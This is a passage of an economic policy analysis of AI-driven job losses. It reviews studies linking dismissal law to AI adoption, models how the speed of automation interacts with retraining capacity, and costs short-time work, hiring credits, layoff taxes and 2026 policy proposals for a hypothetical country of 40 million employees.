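All of this assumes that employers respond to dismissal costs by automating later. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026), a European Commission paper, finds that firms in countries with stricter dismissal law are less likely to use AI. The figures are in Canton's Dutch article, *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026). He combined a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere with the OECD's index for collective dismissals, and adjusted for productivity, industry, size, exports and how easily firms could find skilled staff.

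A one-unit rise in the strictness measure was associated with a 9.5-percentage-point lower chance of using AI. For cloud computing, the difference was 1.9 points and not statistically significant. Canton attributes this to staffing, since a firm can move its files to the cloud without changing anyone's job, while AI means reassigning tasks and sometimes dismissing people. The gap between countries is widest among large firms, which have the most staff to reorganise. He estimates that restructuring in the Netherlands costs about 2.6 years' pay for each worker involved, and more in southern Europe.

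This explanation does not fit the result for digital security tools. Stricter law was associated with 9.9-point lower use of these tools, the largest gap of the three, yet a firm can install them without reorganising its staff. The index may also reflect other differences between countries, such as weaker management or fewer digital skills. The survey covers thousands of firms, but every firm in a country faces the same national law, so the comparison rests on a limited number of countries in a single year.

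Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, have a better design. They compare industries within each country, using data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. This controls for anything that affects a whole country equally, such as its schools or its general attitude to technology. Strict rules on hiring and firing were associated with less AI use in industries with high worker turnover. This fits the formula for the delay if much of that turnover comes from people quitting, since firms wait longer when workers are likely to leave anyway. The rules predate the period studied, so AI use cannot have influenced them. But something else about strict countries could still hold back AI use in these industries, and Cette and colleagues treat their results as associations.

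The OECD has called strict dismissal law a potential key reason for Europe's lag in high technology. The trade unions at TUAC instead blame Europe's fragmented capital markets and shortage of venture capital, and point out that countries with very different dismissal laws invest similarly little in AI. That is a fair reply to the OECD but a weaker one to Canton, because venture capital mostly funds companies that develop AI, and his survey is about ordinary firms using it.

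*Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) studied industrial robots by industry in 19 countries from 2006 to 2016. Stricter dismissal law was associated with fewer robots overall, but the association shifted toward more robots as an industry's capital per worker rose. This held for rules that limit the grounds for dismissal, but not for rules that only add procedure.

One explanation is that dismissal law has two opposing effects on robot purchases. Firms invest less, including in robots, if they can't easily cut staff when sales fall. But workers who are hard to dismiss also have more power to demand higher pay, which gives firms a reason to replace them with robots. That power is greatest where a stoppage leaves expensive equipment idle, as in a car plant, so these firms have the most to gain from robots, which don't bargain.

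Dismissal restrictions can have the same two effects on AI adoption, depending on whether anyone currently holds the job. While a clerk is employed, the cost of dismissing her gives the firm a reason to delay replacing her with software. Once she retires, the firm has to choose between software and a recruit, and the same law makes the recruit more expensive. Strict law may therefore slow the replacement of existing staff but speed up the loss of vacancies. The Danish firms that adopted AI shrank by hiring less, so the second effect may matter more at present.

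Neither set of results can show that dismissal law causes the differences. Governments often choose strict law because of conditions that also affect investment, such as high unemployment or an old industrial base. A better test would use a reform that changed the law for some firms but not for similar ones, as Italy did with a threshold of 15 employees, and compare how much AI the two groups later bought.

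### Time that workers actually use

Even a policy that slows automation can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the worker in case B could find another job after six months of searching, and her work there would be worth 3,500 a month. If a government delays her dismissal by six months, she spends that time doing work that software could do for 1,000 a month.

If she searches during those months and moves at the end, she starts the new job on the same date as she would have after an immediate dismissal, and the economy saves the 6,000 that the software would have cost. If she starts searching only after she is dismissed, she begins the new job six months late. The economy then loses 21,000 of her work there and saves 6,000 on software, a net loss of 15,000. With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if more than five workers in seven use it to find their next job. The low take-up of training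 during short-time work suggests that many might not, though looking for a job is easier to fit around work than a course.

A slowdown can also help people who do nothing with the extra time, if it shortens the queue for other jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this through retraining, which needs teachers and places that a country can't add quickly. In the model, software eventually takes over 35 per cent of all work at either speed. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level on the slower path, and 4.4 years on the faster one. The retraining system can return at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce to jobs each year. Displacement peaks at exactly that rate on the slower path, and at 8.75 per cent a year on the faster one.

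The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force rises from 8 per cent on the slower path to 26 per cent on the faster one. Each extra person displaced at the peak of the slower path costs the others in the queue about 1.3 years of average earnings, because they wait longer and more of them give up looking for work. A dismissal five years later costs those in the queue less than half a year of average earnings. Firms do not pay for these losses, so they have no reason to wait for the queue to shorten.

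Faster automation still brings the gains from AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is better only if AI eventually adds at least 7.2 per cent to output per worker, counting the value of free time to people who stop working, or 12 per cent counting output alone. He compares these thresholds with estimates of 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 per cent from other studies. Only the highest justifies the faster path, and only if free time is counted. The two higher estimates come from OECD work of 2024, and more capable AI could add more. But it could also take over more jobs, and if the final share were 45 per cent instead of 35, the threshold that counts free time would rise from 7.2 to 9.9 per cent.

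Doubling the capacity of the retraining system lowers the threshold from 7.2 to 3.4 per cent. Expanding retraining and job-search help is therefore an alternative to slowing automation that doesn't delay the gains. This expansion takes years, so the best argument for a temporary slowdown is that it gives a government time to carry it out. The model may overstate the queue, since it assumes that every automated job displaces a worker, while many firms will shrink by not replacing people who leave. Young people who can't find a first job would then join the queue instead.

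The delays from dismissal costs are too short for many workers to change occupations. When software improves quickly, a dismissal cost of six months' pay produces a delay of 3.6 months. At the rate at which Americans left routine jobs, less than 1 per cent of workers would move in that time. For a slowdown to work, a government would need to announce how long it will last, pay for retraining from the first day, and track how many people leave exposed occupations each year. If that number does not rise, the slowdown is only postponing dismissals.

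## Costing and combining the instruments when many sectors shed jobs

A policy that helps one insurer's clerks may fail when every insurer, bank and law firm cuts staff in the same two years. Suppose a country has 40 million employees, about as many as Germany, and each costs an employer 4,000 a month. AI permanently takes over the work of 4 million of them, spread evenly over two years, at a cost of 1,000 a month per job. As in the earlier examples, a worker without a job draws 1,600 a month in benefits and stops paying 1,000 in taxes and contributions. If none of the 4 million found other work, the eventual loss to public finances would be 125 billion a year (4 million × 2,600 × 12), or 6.5 per cent of employers' original labour costs.

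### What each instrument would cost

Short-time work at 2,000 a month per idle worker costs 24 billion in the first year, 72 billion in the second and 96 billion a year after that. The 2,000 is realistic because it is 67 per cent of the worker's 3,000 take-home pay, the rate Germany pays parents. At the 60 per cent that Germany pays childless workers, the 96 billion would fall to 86 billion. At 80 per cent, the highest rate for childless workers during the pandemic, it would rise to 115 billion.

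Most of the 96 billion isn't extra spending, because unemployment benefits for the same people would cost 77 billion. Limiting support to 12 months per worker makes a much bigger difference, since the 96 billion then becomes a one-off cost spread over three years. The estimate also assumes that employers pay nothing. If they paid the standard German charge of about 1,840 a month, few would claim.

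A hiring credit of 12,000 that adds one job for every four subsidised hires costs 48,000 per added job, so adding 4 million jobs would cost 192 billion. The French evidence implies a cost per job close to this for a permanent credit. The surprise one-year credit for small French firms cost about a quarter as much per job, which would reduce the total to 48 billion. A permanent credit for all firms could cost 384 billion.

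A hiring credit probably couldn't add 4 million jobs in the two years it takes for the work to disappear. If one in four subsidised hires adds a job, the credit would have to cover 16 million hires, 12 million of which would have happened anyway. If 10 per cent of workers leave each year and employers replace them all, those 12 million hires would take three years.

Dismissing all 4 million workers would cost employers 96 billion at 24,000 each, a figure that assumes long service. At the OECD averages for notice and severance, the total would be 18 billion if every worker had nine months' service, 38 billion at four years and 104 billion at twenty. The software saves employers 144 billion a year, so they would recover even the 96 billion in eight months.

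Employers can't all avoid dismissal costs by leaving vacancies unfilled. A single firm could, because it needs to cut only 10 per cent of jobs and would shrink by 19 per cent in two years if it replaced nobody. But most people who leave a job go to another, and they can't do that if no firm is recruiting. The remaining departures are mostly retirements. If a working life lasts 40 years, one worker in 40 retires each year, which removes about 2 million people in two years. Employers would have to dismiss the other 2 million, at a cost of 48 billion.

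Retirements don't reduce the number of people without work either. In a stable population, about as many young people start looking for a first job as older people retire, so 2 million young people would not find one. The country has 4 million too few jobs in any case, and dismissal law mostly affects who is out of work.

| | Round figure | Range with other evidence | What the range depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
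| Short-time work | 96 billion a year | 86 to 115 billion a year | Share of lost pay that the state replaces |
| Hiring credit | 192 billion | 48 to 384 billion | Which firms qualify, and whether employers expect the credit |
| Dismissal cost | 96 billion | 0 to 104 billion | Workers' length of service, and how many leave by themselves |

### If the loss is concentrated or temporary

Suppose the same 4 million jobs disappear from sectors that employ 8 million people, while the rest of the economy is unaffected. Workers can still leave for other sectors. At a leaving rate of 10 per cent a year, 1.5 million leave and employers must dismiss the other 2.5 million.

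In a temporary version of this scenario, 4 million people have no work for six months and then are all needed again. Dismissing a worker and later replacing her would cost an employer 32,000 (24,000 for the dismissal and 8,000 for the replacement), so the employer would rather pay her 24,000 over the six months while she is idle.

| | Lasting, in all sectors | Lasting, in a few sectors | Temporary |
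|---|---|---|---|
| Public cost if everyone is unemployed | 125 billion a year | 125 billion a year | 62 billion once |
| Short-time work | 96 billion a year | 96 billion a year | 48 billion once |
| Hiring credit | 192 billion, if the jobs exist | 192 billion, with other sectors still recruiting | Mostly wasted, because the jobs come back |
| Dismissal cost of 24,000 | 48 billion in severance | 60 billion in severance | No severance, but 96 billion in pay for idle staff |

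A temporary shock strengthens the case for short-time work most, because its cost stops by itself, and weakens the case for the hiring credit most. Concentrating the losses in a few sectors barely changes the calculations, but it makes the losses easier to handle because a government can limit support to those sectors, as Spain's scheme allows. Real concentrated losses also tend to be smaller. If the affected sectors lost 400,000 jobs, the figures would shrink to a tenth, and those workers would compete for about 4 million ordinary vacancies a year.

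Permanent and temporary job losses can happen at the same time. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research in which up to 90 per cent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of a recession. A short-time work scheme opened in response to a recession would therefore also receive claims for many jobs that are not coming back.

### What changes when every sector cuts at once

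According to Democracy Journal, the United States has roughly as many vacancies as unemployed people. If the imaginary country starts with the same ratio and 4 per cent unemployment, it has about 1.7 million of each. Two years later, unemployment is 13.6 per cent, and 5.7 million people are competing for at most 1.7 million vacancies.

**Holding on to idle workers wastes less.** A worker on zero hours costs the state 3,000 a month, made up of the 2,000 subsidy and the 1,000 she no longer pays. She would cost 2,600 if she were unemployed and nothing if she had another job. If a share u of the workers on the scheme would otherwise be unemployed, short-time work costs the state an extra

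3,000 − 2,600 × u

per worker per month. In Britain's furlough, u was about a third, which gives 2,133. In the all-sector scenario it is close to one, which gives 400.

In Italy's long recession, short-time work took very few jobs from other firms for each job it saved, but in Germany's stronger labour market it kept people from jobs they could have had elsewhere. The claim that short-time work doesn't help people find full-time work rests mainly on East Germany, where people on short time found full-time work about as often as the unemployed.

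Scarce vacancies also change which mistake is more expensive. If a government mistakes a lasting loss for a temporary one and pays for a year of short-time work, the extra cost is 19 billion when vacancies are scarce (u is one) and 102 billion when they are more plentiful (u is a third). If it instead lets firms dismiss everyone in a six-month slump, employers spend 32 billion on finding and training replacements. When in doubt, a government should lean towards short-time work if vacancies are scarce and away from it if they are plentiful. These sums leave out the harm to someone who waits a year before starting to learn a new occupation.

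**Credits may just move jobs between firms.** This is much less certain. The French credit of 2009 did not visibly harm other firms, but it was small and ran in a slump, when firms had work for extra people at a slightly lower cost. In the fast-automation scenario, a credit adds jobs only where people do work that software can't, and elsewhere it mostly affects which firm hires the worker. No credit has been large enough to show how many jobs would come at other firms' expense.

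**Dismissal costs fall due all at once.** A firm of 100 that dismisses 30 people owes 720,000. If it has automated, it saves 90,000 a month and a bank will probably lend it the money. A firm cutting jobs because an automated competitor took its customers owes the same amount but has no such savings to pay it with. Italian short-time work improved survival only among firms that were short of cash, which is indirect evidence that a large bill at the wrong moment could close some firms. EU countries must have guarantee funds that cover certain unpaid claims when an employer is insolvent, so the public could end up paying part of the severance anyway.

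Payroll revenue falls by 48 billion a year while benefits cost 77 billion more. Total revenue may not fall, because the state can tax any of the employers' 144 billion in savings that becomes profit. If competition turns the savings into lower prices, households gain but the state collects less. Anthropic (2026), which sells the kind of AI that would do the automating, warns in its economic policy framework that revenue would shrink as a share of a growing economy, because American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital, while the cost of support rose. The framework also notes that fast productivity growth has historically improved public finances. To recover the combined 125 billion from employers, the state would have to take 87 per cent of their savings, so it would need other sources too.

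### How the instruments get in each other's way

A high dismissal cost makes short-time work easier to abuse. An employer will keep claiming for a worker it no longer needs if the monthly charge is below a certain limit. That limit rises from 84 to about 210 when the dismissal cost rises from 9,600 to 24,000, so a country with strict dismissal law needs to charge employers more. The limit drops to about 50 if hardly anyone leaves except to retire, so a moderate charge is enough in a bad labour market.

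A dismissal cost can also cancel a hiring credit. When automation is a year away, a flat dismissal cost of 24,000 adds 1,825 a month to the cost of a recruit, which more than offsets a credit of 1,000 a month. Severance that grows with service offsets only a third of the credit. Governments that want to combine severance with hiring credits should keep severance low in the first years of a job.

Short-time work subsidies and hiring credits can work against each other. A hospital may have a credit for hiring an admissions clerk while an insurer has a subsidy for keeping her at home on its payroll. One solution is to pay out part of her remaining subsidy when she moves. Suppose she leaves after two months of a six-month entitlement. The state would have paid another 8,000 if she had stayed, and it could instead split half of that between her and the hospital. This saves 4,000 for each person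 who would otherwise have stayed, but costs 4,000 for each person who would have left anyway. Ignoring any extra tax revenue, the offer saves money only if it more than doubles the number of people who move.

### A package with triggers

The package below keeps short-time work brief, uses hiring credits only where they can be checked, and spends most of the money on support for people. The thresholds are judgments, set so that each measure starts when there is evidence of the problem it is meant to address.

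| | Starts when | Stops | What the employer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-time work | The firm's sales and hours have both fallen by 10 per cent | After 6 months, or 12 if sales are still down | Nothing for three months, then 500 a month per idle worker, then 1,000 after month six |
| Longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance | Unemployment has risen by one percentage point within six months | After 12 months of benefits and 24 of wage insurance | Nothing |
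| Hiring credit | Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 10 per cent behind other jobs | After a year, unless a comparison shows that it adds jobs | At least three-quarters of the wage |
| Layoff tax | Always in force | Never | 9,600 per dismissal, payable over 12 months |
| Income floor | Unemployment has been above 8.5 per cent for a year although output has recovered | When unemployment falls | Nothing |

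Short-time work requires a fall in sales as well as hours, so an insurer that automates and keeps its customers cannot claim. A firm that automates during a slump may pass this test, but from the fourth month the charge of 500 a month separates automated jobs from those affected only by the slump, since it is well above the limit of 210.

Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. If the worker in case B moves to a job at 3,500 a month, the state could cover half of the 500 monthly gap for two years, at a cost of 6,000. Anthropic's framework cites American evidence that wage insurance gets more people into work and pays for itself, but describes the results from Canada and Germany as less encouraging.

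The layoff tax stays at six months of benefits even if laid-off workers search for longer, because a tax that followed the actual cost would be highest when firms are weakest. Letting firms pay 800 a month for a year also helps those with little cash.

The threshold in the table would already have triggered a credit in the United States, where the gap for young people reached about 19 per cent in June 2026. But if the trigger is published, employers who see a credit coming postpone hiring. It may be better for the trigger to require the government to decide on a credit within a month, while leaving it free to choose the size, the eligible firms and the date.

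In the all-sector scenario, with 2 million people dismissed and another 2 million unable to find a first job, the package would cost roughly this much.

| | Assumption | Billion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for dismissed workers | 2 million people, 12 months at 1,600 | 38 |
| Allowance for people with no work record | 2 million people, 12 months at 1,000 | 24 |
| Support during retraining | 1 million people, six more months at 1,600 | 10 |
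| Hiring credit | 500,000 added jobs at 48,000 | 24 |
| Short-time work in doubtful cases | 400,000 people for six months | 4 |
| Wage insurance | 1 million people, 24 months at 250 | 6 |
| Layoff tax | 2 million dismissals at 9,600 | −19 |
| Total over about three years | | 87 |

If the economy creates a million jobs in that time, half of them through the hiring credit, 3 million people will have no work when their benefits end. Paying them an income floor of 1,000 a month would cost 36 billion a year, compared with 96 billion for keeping all 4 million on short time. Neither figure includes lost taxes. The number of new jobs is the weakest assumption. With no new jobs, the floor would cost 48 billion a year.

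### When to switch from jobs to incomes

A government can tell when an instrument no longer pays for itself by comparing its cost with the cost of joblessness. An added job that cost 48,000 returns 2,600 a month, so it must last about 18 and a half months to pay for itself. If half of the gain comes at the expense of jobs at other firms, it must last 37 months. If software takes over new jobs sooner than that, paying benefits is cheaper. A government may still prefer the job, because it produces something and because many people want to work, but it should know how much more the job costs than benefits.

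A similar test applies to short-time work. When no other jobs are available, short-time work costs the state 400 a month more than benefits and saves the employer 8,000 if the worker returns. Paying for six months makes sense if the chance that the job comes back is above 30 per cent. For 12 months the chance must be above 60 per cent, and after 20 months the cost exceeds the saving even if the job is certain to come back. The chance usually falls as a claim gets longer, because firms that expect to recover tend to have done so by then.

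*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes setting up both targeted and universal support from the start. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Everyone would also get a small cash payment, financed by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. A universal payment is poorly targeted while most people are still working. In a country with about 70 million adults, paying each 100 a month would cost 84 billion a year, more than full benefits for the 4 million who lost their work. But nobody would have to prove that AI took their job, and the cost gap with targeted benefits narrows as more people lose work.

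Anthropic's framework would move long-running benefits to a common floor more gradually, instead of continuing to tie them to people's old wages. Anthropic argues that after several years, it is hard to justify paying people in proportion to what they once earned. It also warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by tying income more closely to employment.

Solon and Gramm, in an article published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, object to the whole approach. They argue that earlier programmes did little for people changing jobs, raised costs for society, and could idle millions of workers. The poor record of American aid to people who lost work to imports supports the first point. Idleness is less of a concern in this scenario, where more than three people compete for each vacancy. Marinescu finds that generous support generally has a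 limited effect on work, and Anthropic's framework cites studies from the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage job searching.

### The plans published in 2026

The most concrete of the American plans, a bill by Senator Ron Wyden and three colleagues, would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). People who lost their jobs to new technology could get up to 26 more weeks while they retrain, and a "jobseeker's allowance" would cover people outside the normal system, including gig workers.

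The 8.5 per cent trigger would be met late. In the all-sector scenario, unemployment rises by 0.4 percentage points a month and takes 11 months to reach that level. By then, about 440,000 people dismissed in the first five months would have used up 26 weeks of benefits. If a quarter of those without work stopped looking, which is roughly what Levy Yeyati's faster path implies, they would no longer count as unemployed and the rate would take nearly 15 months to reach the trigger. A trigger based on a one-point rise in unemployment would be met in the third month.

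In the scenario, extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks for 2 million dismissed workers costs at most 19 billion, and the retraining support costs at most another 19 billion. Wyden has proposed a separate tax on data-centre operators to raise money for workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that many of the other bills in Congress are about training, which helps only if employers are hiring.

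Anthropic's framework also uses unemployment as its main trigger, with levels at about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent and above historical peaks. In the scenario, unemployment passes the first level in the third month and the second in the fifteenth. Some measures start early, including tax credits for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI, though Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up weak firms and attract fraud. Longer unemployment benefits start at 10 per cent, even later than in Wyden's bill. At that level Anthropic would also support government rules that manage the pace of displacement, provided they apply to every firm. It also recommends tracking wages, underemployment and labour force participation, which would partly make up for what the unemployment rate misses.

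Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies by purpose instead of severity. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" reduce the harm, and "shifts" change the role of paid work. Dismissal restrictions are brakes, hiring credits are steers, and unemployment insurance and retraining are buffers. At the state level, Illinois already prohibits using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers or denying those companies subsidies.

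The framework helps a government notice what its plan leaves out, but it doesn't estimate what the options cost or give a rule for when to move from one to another. Its shifts include a shorter working week, whose cost can be estimated from the scenario. Losing 10 per cent of all work is equivalent to everyone working half a day less each week. Replacing two-thirds of the lost net pay would cost the state 200 a month for each of 40 million people, or 96 billion a year, the same as short-time work for 4 million. Nobody would lose contact with work, and young people could be hired. But employers would have to divide the remaining work evenly, and claims clerks can't fill the hours that a hospital's nurses give up.

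The other plans concentrate on insurance. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* presents insurance as an affordable way to protect workers from disruption by AI. Whether it is affordable depends on how many people claim at once. If 400,000 people each drew 1,600 a month for a year, it would cost each remaining employee 194. If 4 million people did, it would cost each remaining employee 2,130, or 4.4 per cent of the cost of employing them. Collecting premiums before the shock would spread that cost over time, as would government borrowing.

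*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify waiting. The centre's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* questions whether the present system could support millions of people. Equitable Growth also notes that most unemployment benefits exclude people looking for a first job or returning after time away. This gap matters a great deal when firms shrink by not hiring, and in the scenario these people make up half of those without work.

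The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes new programmes and favours strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance. An existing system can start paying sooner, and nobody has to decide whether AI caused a dismissal. That is a good argument for the first year, but unemployment insurance doesn't help the young people it excludes or, once benefits run out, anyone whose job is gone for good. Existing systems can also be slow. Anthropic's framework notes that many American states took months to implement emergency extensions during the pandemic.

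Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes letting workers choose an insurance fund run by a union or another worker organisation instead of the state's. Contributions and benefits would follow the worker, and the fund would also help with training and finding jobs. Unions know their industries, which should help when job losses are concentrated. But if a whole occupation disappeared, all the members of a fund built around it would claim at once, and the fund would have few employers to send them to. The state would still carry the risk, because it would transfer enough money to cover benefits.

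An article in The American Prospect, which Congressman Greg Casar posted on his website, goes further and calls for direct job creation, funded by a tax on AI whose rate would change as needed so that AI never raises unemployment. In the scenario, employing someone at her old pay costs the state 4,000 a month and returns 2,600, so 4 million such jobs cost 67 billion a year net. AI companies' sales to the employers concerned are only 48 billion, so a tax on those sales would have to be 140 per cent. A levy of 1,400 a month on each automated job would raise the same money and still leave the employer saving 1,600. With either tax, the government would have to work out how much of a rise in unemployment AI had caused, and workers would have to learn more in these jobs than they did in East Germany's job creation schemes.

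Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention, because the effects of AI will be uneven. That advice fits when job losses are concentrated in a few sectors that a government can identify, and other employers are recruiting. It fits less well when all sectors are shedding jobs, because workers from the first sectors may run out of benefits before officials identify the later ones.
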